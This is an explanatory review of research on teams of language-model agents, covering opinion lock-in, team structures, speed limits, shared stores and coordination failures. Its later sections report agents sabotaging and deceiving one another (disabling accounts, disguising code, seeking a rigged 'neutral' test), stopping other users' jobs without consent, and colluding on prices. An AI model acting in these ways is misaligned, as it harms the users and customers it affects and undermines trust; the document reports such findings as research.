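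De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied how a whole group can get stuck. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a bias, h, to the earlier formula:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

With h = 0.2, an agent favours the first option, and is equally likely to pick either only when 60% of the others support the second. Suppose β is 2. If the group starts evenly split, each agent picks the first option 69% of the time, and the group moves towards it. But if everyone starts on the second option, an agent picks the first only 4% of the time, and the group settles with about 94% of agents on the second option, even though they favour the first.

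At β = 2, a group can get stuck this way if the bias is smaller than about 0.27. At β = 3.5, roughly the force that 1,000 agents need for unanimity, the limit rises to about 0.49. So the force that lets larger groups agree also makes it harder for them to leave a bad choice.

By this calculation, groups of 50 could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side matched the predictions well. Gemma's preference for "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however, was strong enough that groups always returned to renewable energy. Stubborn agents could also push a group into a stuck state that lasted after they left. The remaining agents had no memory of them but could still see the majority they had created.

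These experiments gave agents only a list of opinions, so better-informed agents could not explain their views. Discussion could help, though groups of agents can also ignore a well-informed minority. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied groups that exchanged messages and found that, with one of the three models tested, groups followed what was asserted instead of what was true. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority may be wrong from the start.

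### Would a simple rule work better?

Choosing between two options is also easier than most group decisions. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange proposals for a number that they all had to settle on. The simulations covered models of different sizes. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, but they often failed to agree even when none of them was trying to disrupt the group, and larger groups did worse. In most failures, the discussion stalled and ran out of time.

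*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) added a standard algorithm from distributed computing to language-model agents. In such algorithms, each agent typically discards the most extreme proposals it receives and moves towards the rest. With the algorithm, groups in which every agent could communicate with every other reached agreement again, including when the agents' own judgement had failed.

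For a choice as simple as k or z, an ordinary program could count the votes and announce the winner to any number of agents. Spontaneous agreement matters more when nobody has set up such a program, for example when agents from many owners meet online. The experiments with letters, words and opinions didn't test that case, because each group consisted of copies of one model.

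## When does a team of agents do better than one agent?

A team of agents can work on several parts of a job at once, and its members can check one another's results. Each member also has its own context (the text a model is working from), so no agent has to fit the whole project into its context. But exchanging messages takes time and computing power, and most messages leave out some of what the sender knows, so even agents that can agree may do a job worse than one agent working alone.

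### Five ways to organise a team

Most teams of language-model agents use one of five structures or a mixture of them:

| Structure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step combines their answers | Agents repeat work, and nobody catches mistakes |
| Orchestrated | One agent assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them | The orchestrator has to read every result |
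| Peer-to-peer | All agents read one another's work, usually over several rounds | Total reading grows roughly with the square of the team's size |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator assigns the parts, and some agents also message one another | Coordination takes many extra steps |
| Shared store | Agents write to and read from a common memory | Useful entries can be hard to find |

Suppose four agents are judging whether a company is a good investment. If they work independently, all four might read the annual report and overlook the same lawsuit. An orchestrator could send one agent to the court records and another to the accounts. If the agents worked as peers, the one that found the lawsuit could tell the one studying the accounts, but every agent would also have to read all the other messages. With a shared store, the agent studying the accounts could search for "legal costs" and find the lawsuit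 without knowing which agent had reported it.

### How much faster can a team be?

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, limits how much time a team can save by working in parallel. If n agents can divide a fraction p of the work, and the rest has to happen in order, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours and 95% of the work can run in parallel. A team of 1,000 agents could finish that part in about six minutes, but the rest would still take five hours. The team would therefore be about 20 times as fast as one agent, and adding more agents could not raise the speed-up above 20. A team of 100 would already be about 17 times as fast as one agent.

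The law leaves out the time that agents spend coordinating. If an orchestrator needs 36 seconds to read each agent's report, it needs one hour for 100 reports and ten hours for 1,000. The whole job then takes about 7 hours with 100 agents and 15 hours with 1,000, so the larger team is slower.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. A team might use the extra agents to search more documents or try more approaches, which could improve the answer without saving any time.

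### Gains and losses on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with every structure in the table except the shared store. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All systems had the same tools and prompts. To match computing budgets, the researchers gave each team member fewer steps than an agent working alone.

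The table shows the average score of single agents and how far above or below it the best and worst teams scored, as a percentage of that average. On financial analysis, for example, orchestrated teams scored 63.1%, which is 80.8% higher than the single-agent average of 34.9%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Orchestrated, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
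| Web research | 31.8% | Peer-to-peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Peer-to-peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrated, −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and team structures, but results differed greatly between tasks that divide easily and tasks that don't. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and an orchestrator could combine what they found. A single agent with the same budget tended to look at less of this material.

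The planning task was to craft items in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used part of its budget on messages about this unnecessary work.

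The budgets may not have been equal in practice. Orchestrated teams and single agents had nearly the same average success rate (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token. This suggests that the teams used about three times as many tokens, which would have biased the comparison in their favor.

Kim and colleagues also measured how mistakes spread, using the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. This measure, which they call trace-level error amplification, was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for orchestrated ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with independent teams failing on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. It still makes sense that orchestration helped, because an orchestrator can reject a bad result, whereas the independent teams just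 joined their members' outputs together.

### Is there a point where teams stop helping?

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent got more than about 45% right. One reason is that a stronger single agent leaves less room to improve. For example, an agent that already scores above about 55% can't gain 80.8%, because its score would exceed 100%. But the overhead of coordination remains even when a task is easy.

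This threshold matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks. But peer-to-peer teams did better than single agents on office work, where single agents already scored 63%, and orchestrated teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where single agents scored only 34%. Whether a task can be divided seems at least as important as how hard it is.

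The statistical case for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, so 260 results from six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 independent ones. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the effect behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant. There was still a statistically significant tendency for systems in general to score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, but that is a different and less surprising finding.

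The model's predictive power was also modest. It explained 37% of the variation in scores among results the researchers had held back when fitting it. A simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated added little. The full model identified the best structure for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, the researchers had fitted it to other results from the same benchmarks, and its predictions were poor for scores on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

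The study covers only small teams, with up to four agents in the main comparison and nine in a side experiment. On average, a single agent took 7 steps per task and a hybrid team took 44. Kim and colleagues extrapolated this growth to predict about 157 steps for a team of ten. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent with too little to reason well.

### A shared store that limits reading

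A team could avoid this problem if its members didn't have to read more as the team grew. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system built around this idea. In a peer-to-peer debate where 16 agents each write 1,000 tokens per round, each agent has to read 15,000 tokens from the others. With 128 agents, each has to read 127,000 tokens, and the group reads more than 16 million per round, most of which are of little use to the agent reading them.

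ScaleMAS agents have no assigned roles and never message one another. They work at their own pace and share a store of short messages, which they use in three ways:

- **Publish** adds a message that describes a piece of finished work and its result. The message also lists any earlier messages that the work built on and explains how it used them.
- **Search** takes a description of what the agent needs and returns a fixed maximum number of messages.
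- **Visit** opens particular messages by address, for instance ones that a search result cites.

In one example, the agents have to identify a West African pastor from clues about her degrees and a podcast. One agent publishes a message naming a candidate, and later publishes another confirming one of the clues. A second agent finds the later message by searching, follows its citation back to the earlier one, and publishes a conclusion based on both. The second agent uses evidence it didn't gather, and neither agent has to wait for the other.

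An agent can choose how often to search, but the amount it reads per search doesn't grow with the size of the group. This makes it important to rank the results well. ScaleMAS gives each message the score

citation weight + (relevance / relevance of the best match).

A new message has a citation weight of 0. Each citation by a later message moves the weight a fixed fraction of the remaining way to 1, and all weights shrink over time. If the fraction is one half, two citations in quick succession raise a new message's weight to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If that message is 60% as relevant to the search as the best match, it scores 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 and ranks above an uncited best match, which scores 1. Messages with no relevance to the search never appear, however often agents cite them.

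### How far does it scale?

Qi and colleagues tested groups of up to 16 agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. Going from one agent to 16 raised the score from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, which involves searching a large collection of web documents, and from 24.0% to 56.0% on a set of mathematical proofs. Scores for fixing software levelled off after eight agents.

They also created a test in which agents look for 20 contradictions planted in a large set of software manuals. For example, one page might describe an operation as working whenever the program can compute the answer, while another describes it as always producing an error. An agent has to connect the two pages to spot the problem. The score rose from 4.1% with one agent to 29.4% with 16. The test didn't penalise false reports, which favours larger groups because they can make more guesses. But the other kinds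 of team had the same advantage and did worse.

Adding agents helped little when they debated or when they worked in a shared context, where every agent reads everything the group writes. On BrowseComp-Plus, going from 2 to 16 debaters increased the tokens used per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. At about 20 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60.0%, compared with 26.0% for 16 agents with a shared context.

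ScaleMAS's score on the contradiction test rose with every doubling of the group, reaching 50.9% with 128 agents. Debate and the shared context did not exceed 7% at any size. On the proofs, ScaleMAS made most of its gains with the first 16 agents and then levelled off just below 60%, while debate peaked at 32 agents and then declined. Limiting what agents read can therefore keep performance from falling as a group grows, but adding agents improves it only if they have useful work to do.

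ScaleMAS improved accuracy far more than speed. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single agent took an average of 304 steps, and agents in a group of eight took 205 each. If steps take equally long, the group finished about 1.5 times as fast but took 5.4 times as many steps in total.

The store also makes a group less dependent on any one member. Qi and colleagues made each agent miss 80% of its steps at random. Eight agents still solved 22% of the proofs, while a lone agent solved 2%. An orchestrated team lost more than half its score when agents missed only 20% of their steps, because the orchestrator sometimes missed steps too.

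### What makes the store work?

Some of a team's advantage comes from giving its agents somewhere to keep notes, which would also help a single agent. Qi and colleagues tested groups of four agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The groups scored 38.0% with no store for notes, 46.8% with a private store for each agent, and 55.1% with a shared store. So about half the gain came from having a store, even without sharing it. One agent with a store scored 38.1%, about the same as four agents without one.

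Ranking messages by relevance alone, without using citations, lowered an eight-agent group's score from 60.0% to 40.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 23.1% to 9.7% on the contradiction test. Listing matching messages in random order worked just as well as ranking them by relevance. Other agents cited a message about twice as often if it named a document containing real evidence, so citations were a useful sign of quality.

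Ranking by citation could also spread a popular mistake, since agents are more likely to see and cite a message that others have already cited. Qi and colleagues found that 85% of the most-cited messages contributed to a correct answer, compared with 29% of the least-cited. But this analysis covered only questions that the group answered correctly, so it doesn't show how often citations led the group to a wrong answer.

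### Could one agent do as well with the same budget?

A team that beats a single agent may simply have used more computing power. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that this explains many of the reported advantages of teams. Their theoretical argument uses a result called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

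I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document can't add information about the answer that the document didn't contain. An agent that sees all of C could write the same messages itself and then answer just as the team would, so in principle it can always do at least as well.

The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it sees and that C contains everything the team knows. The second assumption is reasonable for a question about a short text, but agents that search the web can collect far more than one context can hold. The inequality also does not account for how long the work takes.

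Tran and Kiela tested the idea with four models and five kinds of team on questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace and then the mayor of that town. They set a limit on the number of tokens that each system could use for reasoning, and divided this limit among the members of a team. These are average accuracies for single agents and three of the team types:

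| Token limit | Single agent | One step per agent | Debate | Best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Teams had an advantage only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every higher limit, for each model and set of questions, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. It also used fewer tokens under the same limit. But single agents hardly improved beyond 1,000 tokens, while two team types nearly caught up by 10,000. A team may therefore be a way to use extra computing power once a single agent stops benefiting from it.

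Tran and Kiela also tested the effect of replacing some of the words in the context with random ones. The single agent did better with 30% of the words replaced, but a team whose members each handled one step did clearly better with 70% replaced. Dividing the problem into steps may have helped the team separate useful information from noise. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't give the team an advantage, so a long or cluttered context doesn't always justify using a team.

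The strongest evidence against applying this conclusion to all tasks comes from financial analysis, where Kim and colleagues found that teams did much better than single agents on a similar budget. Tran and Kiela didn't test this kind of work, because they gave their agents no tools. ScaleMAS outperformed other teams that used the same number of tokens, but this is less direct evidence because Qi and colleagues didn't compare it with one agent that had the whole team's budget.

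Giving a single agent more tokens can be difficult because its context eventually fills up. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that a coding agent normally plans and works in the same context, which suits many tasks but can fail on those that are very long or have many parallel parts. Anthropic's alternative is a workflow, in which a script coordinates sub-agents that each have a separate context. The script can choose a different model for each sub-agent and resume from the same point after an interruption.

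A single agent can get some of the same benefit by managing its context better. In Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2.5, clearing a single agent's history whenever its context filled up closed about 80% of the gap between that agent and a swarm. To show that coordination itself helps, a study would have to compare a team with a single agent that has the same budget, a place to keep notes and a good way to clear its context.

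### When to use fewer agents

More recent models can reason more before they answer, so developers can also spend a larger budget on extra reasoning. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concluded that a team can improve results but that developers should also consider paying for more reasoning by one agent.

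Some companies add agents for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes businesses that gave each department or type of problem its own sub-agent, so the system came to resemble the company's organisation chart. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialist sub-agents, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

Anthropic recommends replacing many of these specialists with one agent that loads instructions and tools when it needs them. In its comparisons across several businesses, this design often gave better results than sub-agents, and often at lower cost. Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in three situations:

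- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, and the main agent needs only their results.
- One agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

Teams of agents can also be useful for checking work and for limiting what each agent is allowed to do. For example, a sub-agent that reads customers' emails doesn't need permission to issue refunds. This advice comes from a company that builds such systems, and it fits the experiments fairly well. Splitting work by department is unlikely to help if the parts have to be done in order or need the same information.

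### Do stronger models need teams less?

For a task of fixed difficulty, the advantage of a team over a single agent probably shrinks as models improve, because a stronger model is more likely to solve the task alone. A stronger model can also work without some of the structure that developers built for weaker models. Anthropic gives the example of designs that sort each request into a category and pass it through a fixed series of agents, when a single agent with clear instructions and a few tools could handle most requests.

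The evidence that stronger models gain less from teams is weaker for tasks that are still hard for those models. Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Google's Gemini models without a limit on reasoning. Single agents and teams both improved with newer models, and the single agents usually stayed slightly ahead. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better under every structure, but a model's general ability had no significant effect on how much efficient coordination helped.

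A stronger model can even gain more from a team than a weaker one. On a harder version of the contradiction test, with twice as much text to search, a single copy of Claude-5-Sonnet scored 10.6% and eight copies with ScaleMAS scored 57.5%. The gain was 47 points, compared with 19 points for eight copies of the much weaker Qwen model on the easier version. Both models scored low alone, so they had plenty of room to improve, and Claude may have been better at recognising which messages mattered.

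On web research, Kim and colleagues found that orchestrated teams did better with strong models as sub-agents and a weak one as orchestrator than with the reverse, for all three companies' models. The sub-agents do the searching and reading, and the orchestrator can't make up for evidence they fail to find.

Developers are also giving stronger models larger jobs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents can work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and result, but they have more trouble working as long-term peers that have their own goals and no one in charge.

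## Why do capable agents still coordinate badly?

Teams of agents already failed in recognisable ways when their models were much weaker. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely studied 150 logs of agent teams and identified 14 types of failure. They sorted these into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross-purposes, and poor checking of results, which lets one agent's mistake spread to the others. Their full collection has more than 1,600 logs from seven popular frameworks, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists some of the 14 types, including withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and stopping before the task is done.

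Cemri and colleagues expected better models to remove only some of these failures. They argue that even an organisation of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested far stronger models and suggest that whether better models help depends on why a team fails. An agent that misunderstands a message lacks skill. If no agent has the job of testing the finished product, the team's structure is at fault. Two agents with orders to make incompatible changes have a conflict of interest, however capable they are. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly separates agents that "fail incompetently" from those that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals in ways that cause trouble for the group.

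### Searching apart and building together

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. The group used Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws, while independent agents running the same model, each searching its own part of the code, found 21.

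Most of that difference probably has little to do with coordination. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were also outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. In the core code alone, the group found roughly five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents three, which Anthropic considers comparable. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. It did benefit from choosing where to search, and its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

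When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't spoil the others' search. Building software is harder to divide, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

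The models did coordinate in different ways, though. To add something to the game, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that someone then merges into the shared code. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because they worked separately, with the typical agent working on files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Their games were still poor, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' bad taste in games.

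Copies of one model can also interfere with one another by making the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Asking more often makes sense for one agent but not when all of them do it. Copies of a better model could make the same mistake, so a shared rule about how often to ask may help more than extra intelligence.

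### Facts that never reach the decision

Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. The first has three strengths, which everyone knows about. The second has five, but only one is known to everyone, and each person knows a different one of the other four. Each person sees three strengths against two and prefers the first candidate, even though the second is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Human groups often choose the wrong candidate in this situation because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

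Anthropic gave groups of four agents similar decisions about hiring, investments and property, with 400 runs per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models were right only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

To reach the right answer, an agent has to recognise that information only it has could be decisive, and the others have to give that information more weight than the apparent consensus. The tendency to follow the majority, which helps agents agree on a letter, therefore works against them here. Asking for more criticism doesn't reliably fix this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents critiqued one another and a correct minority view disappeared.

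More trusting agents would be easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could identify it from contradictions between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that people adjust their trust to the situation. Courts, for instance, discount witnesses who have something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents that meet for the first time have no reputations or courts to help them decide whom to trust.

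### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person, when the users' requests compete for something limited but reasonable compromises exist. In each of four simulated settings, a single agent that served everyone did better than a team of these agents.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted jobs done overnight on a shared token budget. For example, the jobs in one scenario needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible value. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64%, teams that could exchange messages averaged 30%, and teams that couldn't averaged 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

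Splitting such a budget evenly can leave every job unfinished, so someone has to decide which jobs to drop. In larger teams, most agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher.

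Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped Claude teams of every size. With four or eight users, a team whose leader ranked the jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the leader was told to spend the budget where it did the most good per token, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

In a second setting, knowing the priorities seemed to matter more than having a leader. Four users each wanted a software fix merged before a deadline, but the machines that test the code couldn't handle all four in time. In the hardest scenario, teams achieved 65% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a leader without guidance lowered these scores to 38% and 44%. The scores rose to 95% and 96% when the leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader dropped the least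 important fix at the start. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% with no leader. These last results come from only about five runs each.

The third setting was a fully booked clinic. An urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. A run counted as a success for the urgent patient only if the displaced patient also got a new slot. In half the scenarios, the patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the others, the facts arrived over two to five calls, and different agents might hear them.

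| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, several calls | Team, several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts most clearly hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering its coordinator's result by 4 points and its team's by 36. Opus 5 teams did equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered, so something else must have caused their poor results. When the facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients these teams missed. The agents often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

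Sending messages didn't help much here. For every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, teams that relied on shared patient notes did as well as or better than teams with messages. Better instructions helped far more. Paliskara and colleagues told agents to accept only a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information even when it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both teams then scored higher than the coordinators had without those instructions.

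In the last setting, agents placed a joint food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. The agent that placed the order had been sent a message about the request in 94–99% of completed team runs, but had that message in its context when it ordered in only 47–67%. A program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs. Simply rerunning the failed cases rescued 46% and 30%, and allowing only a leader to place the order rescued about as many as rerunning. A leader helps when nobody is setting priorities, but doesn't stop an agent from ordering before it reads its messages.

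### When instructions can't all be followed

The users in those settings could compromise, but Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions did not allow compromise. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others.

The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all.

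More capable models weren't always gentler. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language was fastest and let the winner keep the program, which meant the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. In one of these runs, the agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. No agreement could have satisfied all three users, so the best option was probably to ask a person to decide, as some agents did.

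### Nobody's job

Agents can also fail when they share a goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams were often better at their work than a single agent but behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In the main experiment, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27. That would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73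 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget, and teams missed many more cases than a single agent running the same model.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, an idea from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. An agent responsible for one part of a program might never run all of it. If it does, and sees that the program misses sick patients, it may treat the failure as another agent's responsibility.

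To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each agent's log and record whether the agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen the program miss patients, and tried to fix it. Claude had to support every "yes" with a quotation from the log. If diffusion of responsibility explains the gap, teams and single agents that behave alike in these three ways should get similar results. The table shows each arrangement's lead over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, before and after a statistical adjustment for the three behaviours.

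| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the safety lead's. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the teams that tested their programs may have differed in other ways.

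The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. It had to make sure the complete program met the safety goal, and it could change anyone's code. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It barely affected how often agents tested the program or fixed problems, so it probably worked by making each programmer's decisions more cautious.

Group chat gave agents a place to mention a problem but didn't make anyone responsible for solving it. Its effect ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Bystander research would predict this last result, since each agent can easily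 leave a shared duty to the others.

The explanation works less well for a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. A single agent scored 12.4 points higher on safety than the basic team, but the three behaviours explained only 16% of this gap, and that share could be due to chance. Adding a safety lead alone raised the team's safety score by 1.5 points, adding the document alone raised it by 5.3, and adding both raised it by 8.5. In both tasks, safer programs also did worse on the business goal, so the teams' lower safety scores partly reflect different priorities, not just worse work. All the models in the study were versions of Claude.

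### Would better models fix this?

Failures of skill are the most likely to shrink as models improve. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on long tasks in an online role-playing game, where each agent had its own role and abilities. The best of four models completed 52% of the tasks. Agents confused their roles, failed to communicate and lost track of shared plans. The models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mythos 5's lead on hidden profiles suggests that stronger models would coordinate better.

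Failures of structure show no such trend. On the sepsis task, teams fell furthest behind a single agent with Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. The share of cases its teams caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer who tests one agent therefore can't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

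Training agents to step in whenever they see a problem might narrow the gap, but staying within an assigned task is often sensible, and an agent that takes the initiative too freely can do damage. Giving one agent the authority to fix the whole system removes the need to make every agent more assertive. This supports Cemri and colleagues' view that organisation matters as well as ability, though a very capable manager agent might eventually learn to appoint a safety lead without a person telling it to.

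### When coordination works too well

Coordination can also succeed at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a pricing game. They all sold the same product, bought it at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose there are three sellers and 30 customers, each willing to pay up to 15. If all the sellers charge 15, each serves ten customers and makes a profit of 50. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all 30 customers and makes 120. The others have the same reason to undercut it, so the price falls to just above 10 and nobody makes much profit.

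The sellers would earn more if they agreed not to compete. When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". In the example, keeping the price at 15 would earn the sellers 150 in total, all of it from customers who could otherwise have paid about 10.

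Removing the private channel didn't stop this. The agents watched one another's public listings and matched prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Economists use the term tacit collusion for sellers keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. Matching prices don't prove tacit collusion, since competing sellers would also charge the same. An investigator would need to check how far prices stayed above 10. Tacit collusion is also harder to forbid than a secret agreement, because sellers have legitimate reasons to look at competitors' prices.

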